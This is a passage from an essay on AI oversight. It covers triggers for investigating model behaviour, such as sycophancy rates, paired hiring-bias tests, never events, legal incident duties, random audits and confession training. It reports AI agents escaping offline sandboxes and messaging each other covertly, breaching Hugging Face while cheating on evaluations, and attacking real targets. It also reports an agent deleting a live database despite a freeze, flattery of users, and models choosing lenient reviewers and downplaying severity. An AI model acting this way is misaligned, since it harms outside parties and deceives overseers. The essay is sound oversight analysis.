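Part of this was ordinary deviation. The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so OpenAI could have caught the change by measuring sycophancy in both versions. But going back to an earlier version removed only the increase. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update, and its endorsement rate on the advice questions was already 91 per cent.

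OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Counting all answers, GPT-5, released that August, explicitly endorsed about 4 per cent of the harmful statements, compared with about 15 per cent for GPT-4o. On ordinary advice, however, GPT-5 endorsed users more often by the same measure, in 39 per cent of its answers compared with 19 per cent for GPT-4o. The two were level only among answers that took an explicit position.

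The problem persisted in October 2026, when *Why do large language models agree with users* (Sandle, 2026) described it as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models. The same month, Coirault (2026) wrote in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* that many chatbots on their default settings still call even a silly question excellent, but that a team of researchers had managed to curb the habit. Cheng's figures come from models that are now old, so current models may not have the same rates.

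### Paired testing

People were a useful baseline for sycophancy because they are less sycophantic than the models, but they are a poor one for faults they share with the models, such as racial bias in hiring.

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and the model rejects a qualified applicant with a distinctively Black name. The rejection doesn't look odd, because screening systems routinely reject people and a plausible reason is usually available. To find out whether the name mattered, the company needs to know what the model would have done with the same application under another name, but no such application exists.

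In *paired testing*, the tester makes two versions of a case that differ in one attribute, gives both to the system and compares the results. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending out invented résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They made four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real job postings. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

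Only pairs with different answers provide evidence of a gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and *n* the total number of pairs, then

gap in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) ÷ n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *n* was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should have split about evenly. McNemar's test checks this by calculating

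(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so luck is not a reasonable explanation.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs, so a reviewer reading individual decisions would have had almost no chance of seeing the bias. Comparing the model with human recruiters would not have helped much either. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies that found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction, which is close to the model's gap.

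Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap in either direction. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias, but they did not test this. They used only one set of instructions and asked for one-word answers, so a company that asks for scores or written reasons might get different results.

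*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias from names in four models that assessed 210 résumés. But when the models had to choose between two résumés, their choice depended on which one came first. A paired test reveals only the effect of the attribute the tester changes, so a test of names would not have revealed the effect of order. A tester who always put the same group first could mistake that effect for bias against the other group.

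The choice of names matters too, since a name may suggest age or class as well as race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, so the result depends less on the associations of any single name.

Paired testing could also expose sycophancy without a human baseline. A tester could describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and ask each time who was in the wrong. If the model regularly sides with whoever is speaking, it must be responding to something other than the facts of the quarrel.

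### Asking about the rate

An overseer who finds a fault like this can easily make the mistake of asking about a single response. If they ask why GPT-4o praised the person who left rubbish on a tree, they might conclude from the transcript that it was because the person had looked for a bin. They could probably find a different plausible answer in each of the next hundred transcripts, but none would explain why the model sides with nearly everyone.

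In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015), the philosopher Sally Haslanger illustrates what is missing with an example. She puts a treat inside a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls into a gully. It is better to explain where the treat ended up by saying that it was inside a ball that rolled into the gully than by tracing its path through the air and down the hill. The first explanation would still be right if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger, and it suggests what to do differently next time. This is a *structural explanation*, which explains what happens to a thing by the larger arrangement it belongs to.

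Haslanger takes another example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. She got it because hers was the best exam and the teacher allowed only one A. The quality of her exam is only part of the explanation, because if five students had written exams that good, four would still have missed out. Anyone who wants to know why so few students get As has to ask about the grading rule rather than Mary's exam.

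OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is structural in this sense. If users prefer agreement and training rewards what users prefer, the model will often agree, whatever a particular user asks. The useful question is therefore why the model endorses users 91 per cent of the time while people do so 39 per cent of the time. Nobody can answer that from a single transcript, or even see from one that there is a difference to explain.

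Haslanger also draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* makes a process happen now, and a *structuring cause* is why the process has the result it does. The user's message triggers the flattery, while the training is why such messages lead to flattery. Reading transcripts mostly reveals triggering causes. In *What is social structural explanation?*, Ross (2021) develops Haslanger's idea by arguing that a social structure can explain an outcome by acting as a causal constraint.

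People can reason structurally from an early age, but the way they talk often doesn't show whether they are doing so. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo (2018), in *The development of structural thinking about social categories*, told 156 children and adults about a school where girls usually played a game called Yellow-Ball. Half the participants learned that the girls' classroom made that game easier to play than the other game. Older children and adults who knew this thought a girl more likely to change games if her circumstances changed. But participants accepted the explanation "because she is a girl" equally readily whether or not they knew about the classroom's effect.

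*Structural thinking about social categories* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2020) reports the same ambiguity in three studies with 281 people. Someone who says that a man has a badly paid job "because he is an immigrant" may mean that immigrants are less capable, or that they face barriers other people do not.

These studies were about people, but explanations of an AI system's behaviour can be just as ambiguous. "It flattered the user because it is a language model" might mean that such models flatter by nature, or that developers train them on users' approval. Only the second meaning identifies a cause that developers could change.

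A structural explanation needs evidence like any other. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". A developer could test the account more directly with a paired test in which only the use of thumbs-up ratings in training changes. This would involve training two versions of a model, one with the ratings and one without, and comparing how often each endorses users.

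### Does everything need explaining?

If normal behaviour can call for an explanation, perhaps any behaviour can. Models write in full sentences, favour certain words and answer within seconds. An overseer could question each of these habits by contrasting it with an alternative, since people answer more slowly and another model might favour other words. Overseers would never finish if they didn't sometimes accept "Why not?" as an answer.

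The burden is smaller than it looks, because one question about a rate covers every session. The organisation with a million sessions a month might have a few dozen recurring behaviours worth measuring, and an answer about one of them stays useful until the model, its instructions or its work changes. But even a few dozen inquiries could be expensive, so they need a limit.

Overseers could reasonably ask for an explanation of ordinary behaviour only if it conflicts with a stated standard, differs from what a competent person would do, or affects a great many people. These conditions draw partly on the baselines described earlier, but not on the two purely statistical ones. Reading a project's git history during an ordinary job meets none of them, unless so many agents do it that it affects a great many people. GPT-4o's sycophancy met all three, because OpenAI's specification discouraged it,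 people were much less sycophantic, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The number of people affected is too loose a test by itself. ChatGPT's habit of using bullet points also reaches hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't need an inquiry. The number matters when each case might do a little harm. Suppose one in a thousand of those weekly users asked about a quarrel. Suppose also that the model explicitly endorsed 39 per cent of them, GPT-5's rate on the advice questions, while human advisers would have endorsed 12 per cent. Each week, the model would tell about 135,000 people they were right when a human adviser would not have. Most of those conversations would do little damage, but together they could do more than a single dramatic failure.

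In hiring, a biased model that many employers use also affects more applicants than any one biased recruiter could. Gao and colleagues note that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Comparing an AI with a competent person won't reveal a fault that competent people share, as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap showed. The overseer then has to rely on a stated standard, such as equal treatment regardless of race. But a standard helps only if somebody measures behaviour against it. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but no release test checked for it.

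The limit is weakest when people disagree about the standard itself. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in favour of Black names as unacceptable as one in favour of White names, but someone else might think a small gap in favour of Black names makes up for discrimination by other employers. Sycophancy raises similar disagreements. Cheng and colleagues say they measured how common endorsement is and did not define ideal behaviour, which varies between people and cultures. Their human answers came from newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit comments, and a close friend might be gentler. OpenAI also points out that being supportive is desirable and that one default personality cannot suit everyone.

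People who disagree about whether a behaviour is wrong may still agree that they want to know its cause. Someone who took GPT-4o's agreeableness for kindness might reconsider after learning that training had rewarded it for collecting thumbs-up ratings. An inquiry can therefore begin before anyone settles the standard, although the dispute will return when someone has to decide whether to change the model. The harder problem is that developers usually write the specifications for their own models. A developer that would rather not examine a profitable habit can leave the standard vague, and outsiders without access to the model's outputs may never learn how common the habit is.

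## Triggers that do not depend on unusualness

A busy overseer may not think to check a behaviour against a standard until something looks odd. An organisation can avoid this by deciding in advance that certain events always require an explanation, even if they surprise no one. It may also have legal duties to explain, and it can review random sessions or act on reports from people or the models themselves.

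### Events that always require an investigation

Hospitals already treat some of their worst mistakes this way. In 2001 Ken Kizer, a former head of the National Quality Forum, a US healthcare body, introduced the term *never event* for shocking errors such as operating on the wrong part of the body. According to PSNet's *Never Events* (2019), the term now covers events that are easy to identify, serious and usually preventable. The US list has 29, including leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires an inquiry into why each one happened, called a root cause analysis.

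A never event requires the same analysis however often it occurs. One study estimated that a typical hospital might operate on the wrong site once every five to ten years, and another estimated that the United States has more than 4,000 surgical never events a year, so a mistake that astonishes a hospital may be familiar to a national regulator. A hospital also cannot skip the analysis because the last few patients recovered. NASA reasoned that way when it kept flying the shuttle because damaged O-rings had held before.

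England's National Health Service (NHS) uses the same term but a different test. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines never events as "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards against them exist. One such safeguard is a connector shaped so that a syringe can't deliver medicine by the wrong route. Many English never events cause no serious lasting harm, but they count because a safeguard that should have prevented them failed.

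An AI developer can use both tests. A rule based on harm might require an inquiry whenever an agent enters an outside computer system without permission. A rule based on barriers might require one whenever an agent that should be offline reaches the internet, even if it does nothing there. The second rule applies earlier and doesn't depend on whether the agent happens to cause harm.

### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

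OpenAI had several chances to demand an explanation from its models before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work offline and, in many cases, without contact with one another. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages in an internal OpenAI service.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May. A security monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. The next day the security team opened an incident, closed off the access it knew about and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or how significant the contact between agents was.

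Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and by the next day investigators had connected the agents to Hugging Face. In July the company had repaired the service without finding out why its agents behaved that way, and the agents soon found new ways to do the same things.

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. McKerchar notes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the search followed OpenAI's disclosure.

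The barrier rule would have covered both companies' cases before any model entered an outside system. OpenAI's staff had already seen disallowed internet access in May, and Anthropic had told Claude that its environment had no internet access. But the rule works only if something detects the connection. Anthropic's search of its transcripts produced millions of candidates, because text that mentions a web address doesn't prove that an agent reached it. A record of network connections, kept where the agent can't change it, would be a better detector.

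The barrier rule also would not have covered a related incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported the incident on 4 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it broke no barrier by being online, and only a rule about what it did there would have applied.

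### The questions that followed

Anthropic first said, on 30 July, that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

Investigators restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts, edited the evidence they saw and checked whether their actions changed. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal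 research model had stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the repeated runs.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It searched for a cause in their training but could not identify a single one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. METR agreed to investigate independently.

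The misconfigured internet connection was a true explanation of the incidents, and Anthropic believes that isolating the environments properly would have prevented them. A developer could reasonably have stopped there if the events had been trivial, but they were serious enough that Anthropic had reason to ask how the models would behave the next time a barrier failed.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes one critic who wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it had rationalised its behaviour. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

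The agents were cheating on an evaluation of 898 tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they continued the intrusion because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked how they had found it. Continuing therefore did not raise their scores.

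The company also asked why nobody had stopped the models. It had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. When it tested its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The alert itself therefore triggers a demand for explanation, because the agent's work can't continue on the assumption that someone will look into it later. The drawback is that some harmless work will stop when responders can't reach an answer in time.

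Severity triggers miss small harms that add up. Sycophancy may affect millions of people, but no single flattering answer would belong on a list of never events.

### When the law requires an explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) identifies three conditions that determine when American society and law oblige people to explain their decisions.

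A decision warrants a demand for explanation only if it meets two conditions. First, it must have affected somebody else. An investor who loses a client's money may well owe the client an account of their strategy, which they would owe nobody if the money were their own. Second, it must be worth knowing whether the decision was a mistake, because the answer could lead to compensation or better decisions in future. A casino, for example, has no reason to ask a winning roulette player to explain the bet.

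Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error. Often the reason is that something looks wrong, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, or a lender treats two apparently identical applicants differently. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues also count a decision-maker's having the power and incentive to benefit at others' expense, so company directors may have to explain a decision even when it looks proper. An overseer could apply the same reasoning to an agent that writes the tests for its own code, and require it to justify each test it removes.

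The conditions are matters of degree, so people may demand an explanation with less evidence of a mistake if an injury is serious and easy to compensate. Some areas of law depart from the pattern. In some discrimination cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a group are enough to make the decision-maker explain it, which suits faults that nobody could see in a single decision. Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone can owe damages however it arrived at the design, so the court doesn't need an explanation.

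### The European rules

The EU's AI Act contains two duties close to a demand for explanation. Both concern *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and essential services.

The first follows a *serious incident*. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious harm to property or the environment". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the company that provides the system must report such an incident once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

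The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule makes sense for any inquiry, because a developer that retrains or replaces a model on the first day may destroy its best evidence. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

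The second duty, in Article 86, begins with a request. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be unusual. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the answer probably wouldn't show that the same application would have succeeded under another name. The applicant also has to suspect something, or at least care enough to ask.

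The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Because Articles 73 and 86 apply only to high-risk systems, they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

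Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has placed a separate duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". They must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### California's SB 53 and a borderline case

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

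- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

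A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. Unlike the EU's Article 73, the rule doesn't require the developer to find out why the incident happened.

In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a real security vendor's database. Article 73 would probably not apply, because the model was taking a test rather than working as part of a high-risk product. Article 55 could apply if the intrusion counted as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, but lawyers could dispute both.

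The incident caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so the closest match in SB 53 is the fourth kind of incident. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. The model's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation. That claim may have been self-serving, but it is hard to call it a deceptive technique against the developer. On a natural reading, a developer that discovered this incident could therefore have no clear duty to report it under any of these rules.

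A big advantage of a legal duty is that a developer can't waive it when the schedule is tight. But legislators write these definitions for events that matter to the public, so a developer that used them as its only triggers would rarely have to explain anything until somebody had been hurt.

### What a random audit can find

In a *random audit*, a reviewer closely examines sessions drawn by chance, whether or not anything flagged them. To work out how likely an audit is to find a fault, suppose the fault occurs in a share *r* of sessions. The chance that one session doesn't contain it is 1 − r. If the reviewer draws *n* sessions independently, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

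1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 5 per cent of sessions, the chance that 100 reviews include at least one faulty session is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The last column shows how many sessions the ten reviewers in the running example could read in a month if they did nothing else.

| How common the fault is | 100 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 9,600 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of sessions | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
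| 1% of sessions | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% of sessions | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% of sessions | 1.0% | 9.5% | 61.7% |

One person could do 100 reviews in about two working days and would almost certainly find any fault that occurs in at least 5 per cent of sessions, even if the fault isn't new or every other model shares it. If a fault occurs in one session in 10,000, as serious problems do in the running example, the same 100 reviews would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

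Audits and deviation flags therefore catch different kinds of problem. A monitor that flags departures from a baseline can find a rare or sudden behaviour among a million sessions, but it can't find a fault that has always been there. An audit reliably includes examples of a constant fault but nearly always misses a rare one. An organisation that can do only a little reviewing should do some of each, because doing more of one won't make up for lacking the other.

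Random selection also gives an estimate of how common a fault is. If five of 100 audited sessions contain it, the true rate is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. Flagged sessions can't be used for this estimate, because the monitor selected them for being suspicious. If none of the 100 audited sessions contains the fault, the true rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, by the rule from the shuttle example.

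The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault on seeing it, which is doubtful for the faults that audits should be best at finding. A model that takes the user's side in a quarrel may look helpful in any one transcript. If a fault occurs in 5 per cent of sessions but a reviewer recognises it only one time in ten, the chance of noticing it in 100 reviews falls from 99 to 39 per cent, the same as for an easily recognised fault that occurs in 0.5 per cent of sessions.

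Auditors can improve their chances of catching problems by writing down why the agent took each important step and checking the step against the specification. They can then demand an explanation for any step that they can't account for or that breaks the specification, even if it looks routine.

Random sampling is more likely to find rare problems if the pool of transcripts is narrowed first. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among roughly 481 million transcripts. A reviewer would have to read about 48 million of those at random to have an even chance of finding one of the seven. Anthropic's first search covered only the 141,000 or so transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were in that pool, so a reviewer would have the same chance after reading about 16,000. That is still a lot of reading, and the pool left out the seventh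 run.

### Reports from users and staff

People who use or work on a system can report problems that nobody thought to look for. They don't need a baseline or a list of faults to do this, but they must be bothered enough to complain. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits and eventually to the goblins.

Users therefore report behaviour that annoys them but seldom report behaviour they like, such as a model always taking their side. They also can't report behaviour they never see, such as an agent leaving a skipped test out of its summary.

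Outside organisations can notice some problems more easily than the developer because they suffer the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. A developer whose models can reach outside systems should make it easy for outsiders to report a model's misbehaviour, and should treat such a report as a trigger for demanding an explanation.

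Staff see far more than users do, but their reports have to reach someone who can act on them. The team that saw the agents' messages in late May had information that the leaders of the July response lacked. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Requiring a written answer to every tester's concern before release might have held back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it would also let one anxious tester delay every launch.

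SB 53 covers a small part of this. Large developers must give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. That requirement makes a report harder to ignore, but it applies only to catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53.

### Models that report themselves

A model could in principle report problems in its own behaviour that no monitor or person would notice. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which tested a way to make such reports honest. The model first gives its ordinary answer and then, on request, writes a *confession*, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit.

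During training, the method rewards a confession only for being honest, and this reward has no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore loses no reward by admitting it. If describing what happened is easier than inventing a convincing cover story, training should favour honest confessions.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating or ignoring instructions. On average, it both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, that would mean it failed to confess about one time in five. The model often confessed even before this training, and the training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

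Models without confession training are much less forthcoming when reporting is voluntary. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or a person. In some tasks, they planted a hint in a maths or science question to see whether it would sway the model's answer. In others, the model had access to personal details, such as the user's age, while giving advice. GPT-5 judged which sessions contained misbehaviour that the model should have reported.

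When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of those cases on average. When the instructions required at least one use of the tools, reports rose to about 87 per cent of the number warranted. When the models' evaluation depended on using the tools, reports reached 147 per cent of that number, so many must have been unnecessary. A developer that pressed its models to confess could therefore create a new source of false alarms.

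In Golchin and Wetter's study, the models reported 478 cases that the judge rated as medium or high severity, but labelled 474 of them as low. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. An organisation that sorted reports by the model's own severity rating would put nearly all of these cases last.

The models also preferred lenient reviewers. When they could choose between an AI monitor and three people described as junior, senior and lead, they mostly chose the AI or the junior person, and almost never the lead. They often said they chose the AI because it was efficient, although the tool descriptions did not mention efficiency.

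The study rated severity by how much the hint or personal detail shaped the answer, whether or not anyone could be harmed. Giving a 68-year-old different financial advice because of their age could count as severe bias, though many advisers would do the same. The 16 per cent therefore measures how often these models volunteered a report under one set of definitions, not how often a model would report breaking into a company.

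The two results are compatible, because one model answered a direct request after training, while the others had to volunteer the information. Golchin and Wetter also describe work by Lee and colleagues, who trained agents to use a tool to report their own scheming. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. Asking a model for a report after every session is probably better than waiting for it to offer one.

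Even a direct request won't reveal misbehaviour that the model doesn't recognise or won't admit. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, the model's answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. An overseer can sensibly treat a confession as a trigger, but should ignore how serious the model says the misbehaviour was and shouldn't take silence as a sign that nothing happened.

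### The case against fixed lists

Never events, legal definitions and reporting rules depend on someone writing down in advance what matters. The main criticism of such lists is that they omit what nobody foresaw. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The company has now added one but expects other gaps remain.

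Lists also encourage narrow readings. A developer could tell itself that its agent only "reached" an outside system and did not "enter" it, much as lawyers could argue over whether the Mythos 5 incident harmed any property. If an event falls outside the definition, staff may feel permitted not to ask for an explanation.

The NHS has found further problems in practice. In NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*, only 8 per cent of 864 respondents wanted to keep the system as it was, while 48 per cent preferred a new one that would not require every event to be wholly preventable. Critics said that listed events set off intensive investigations regardless of what anyone could learn from them, took time from more useful work and encouraged people to blame staff. Listing an event did not seem to make it rarer by itself. The events that had become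 rarer had stronger safeguards, such as equipment that makes the mistake difficult.

NHS England's *Appendix* to the consultation shows how weak many of the other safeguards were. To prevent wrong-site surgery, for example, hospitals relied mostly on checklists and staff remembering to pause, which they did less reliably under time pressure. England still recorded 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026, including 166 wrong-site surgeries, according to a newsletter by Jeremy Hunt, chair of Patient Safety Watch. An investigation that ends with another reminder to be careful is unlikely to change much.

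Defenders of lists can reply that judgement also fails, usually when it matters most. The people who saw disallowed internet access at OpenAI in May needed a rule that such access stops the run until someone explains it, so that nobody had to weigh the delay against a vague worry. Some respondents to the NHS consultation wanted to keep the framework because they thought public accountability would suffer without it. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates healthcare in England, pointed out that other safety-critical industries can largely automate their strongest barriers, whereas healthcare depends on people. An AI developer can automate many of its barriers, so its inquiries are more likely to end in a repair that works.

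The reply is convincing for a short list of grave events, but less so for a long one. If every item triggers a full inquiry, a list of 200 items will use up the reviewers' time on cases they learn little from. The items should describe results, such as "an agent reached a system outside its task", rather than methods, because agents will change their methods. The list also needs a clause that lets any reviewer demand an explanation for something comparably serious that isn't on it. After each serious incident, the organisation can check whether any item would have applied early enough to help, and add one if none would.

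## Which cases to ask about first, and when an answer is enough

An organisation that uses several triggers will have more cases than it can investigate. In the same week, a monitor might flag an odd turn of phrase, an agent might delete a live database, and a random audit might show that a chatbot agrees with nearly everyone who asks it for advice. Reviewers have to decide which case to investigate first, and later whether the answer is good enough to close it.

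### What an inquiry is worth

One way to compare cases is to weigh what an inquiry will probably achieve against what it costs. The team opens an inquiry when

p × H × d + L > C

where

- *p* is the chance that the problem is real
- *H* is the harm it will do if it continues
- *d* is the chance that an explanation leads to a remedy
- *L* is the value of what the answer teaches about other cases
- *C* is the cost of the inquiry.

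*H*, *L* and *C* have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The formula is an illustration, not an established rule.

A departure from a baseline mainly affects *p*, which for an unread flag is the monitor's precision. *H* rises with the severity of an event and the number of people it affects. Cases covered by a legal duty and never events stay outside the formula, because the organisation has to investigate them whatever the formula gives.

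Both *d* and *L* concern what we would gain from an answer, like the forward-looking triggers that Liquin and Lombrozo found prompt people's curiosity. In their example, an explanation of why some people are allergic to cats will probably reveal something about the immune system that applies well beyond cats. Similarly, an inquiry with a high *L* will probably reveal something about AI systems that applies well beyond the case at hand.

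England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body already makes similar choices, considering potential harm, the scale of the issue, health inequalities and the potential to drive improvement, according to Patient Safety Learning (2024). The formula has no term for inequality and counts a dollar of harm the same whoever suffers it. A team that cares about inequality would have to add a term for it.

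### Three cases

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | p | H | d | L | p × H × d + L | C | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless verbal habit in 0.5% of outputs | 0.05 | $100,000 | 0.8 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | 0.6 |
| One deletion of a live database | 0.6 | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $320,000 | $50,000 | 6.4 |
| Flattering agreement in 40% of advice conversations | 0.7 | $1,600,000 | 0.4 | $50,000 | $498,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 |

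The team allows a 5 per cent chance that the verbal habit, which looks harmless, comes from a training fault that will cause trouble elsewhere. For the database, *p* is only 0.6 because somebody may have authorised the deletion. *H* covers the two further deletions the team expects over the next year, at $500,000 each. It excludes the data already lost because an inquiry can't bring that back. For flattery, the team assumes that 800,000 of two million advice conversations a year contain flattering agreement, which does an average of $2 of harm in each.

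The team should therefore investigate the deletion and the flattery but not the verbal habit. If it can run only one inquiry at a time, it should start with the deletion, because that inquiry offers the most benefit per dollar.

A ranking by surprise alone gives a different order. If the deletion is the only one in a million sessions, its surprisal is 13.8 nats, compared with 5.3 for the verbal habit and 0.9 for the flattery. A team using this ranking, with time for two inquiries, would investigate the deletion and the verbal habit but not the flattery.

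The deletion resembles a real case. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive said the company had since begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

That kind of barrier works whatever the agent's reason was, so *H* should include only the harm that would remain with the barrier in place. If a barrier prevented 90% of future deletions in the invented case, *H* would fall to $100,000 and the inquiry would be worth exactly its $50,000 cost. The team might still want to know why the agent ignored the freeze, since it could ignore other instructions too, but that is a reason to raise *L*.

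### Working with bad guesses

Nobody knows the dollar cost of wrongly telling someone they were right in a quarrel. If it averages 20 cents instead of $2, the flattery inquiry is worth about $95,000, less than half its cost.

But the team only needs to judge whether the true figure is likely to be above about 67 cents per flattering conversation, the point at which the decision changes. For the deletion, the inquiry is worth doing at any *p* above 0.06, so reviewers don't need to settle whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.7.

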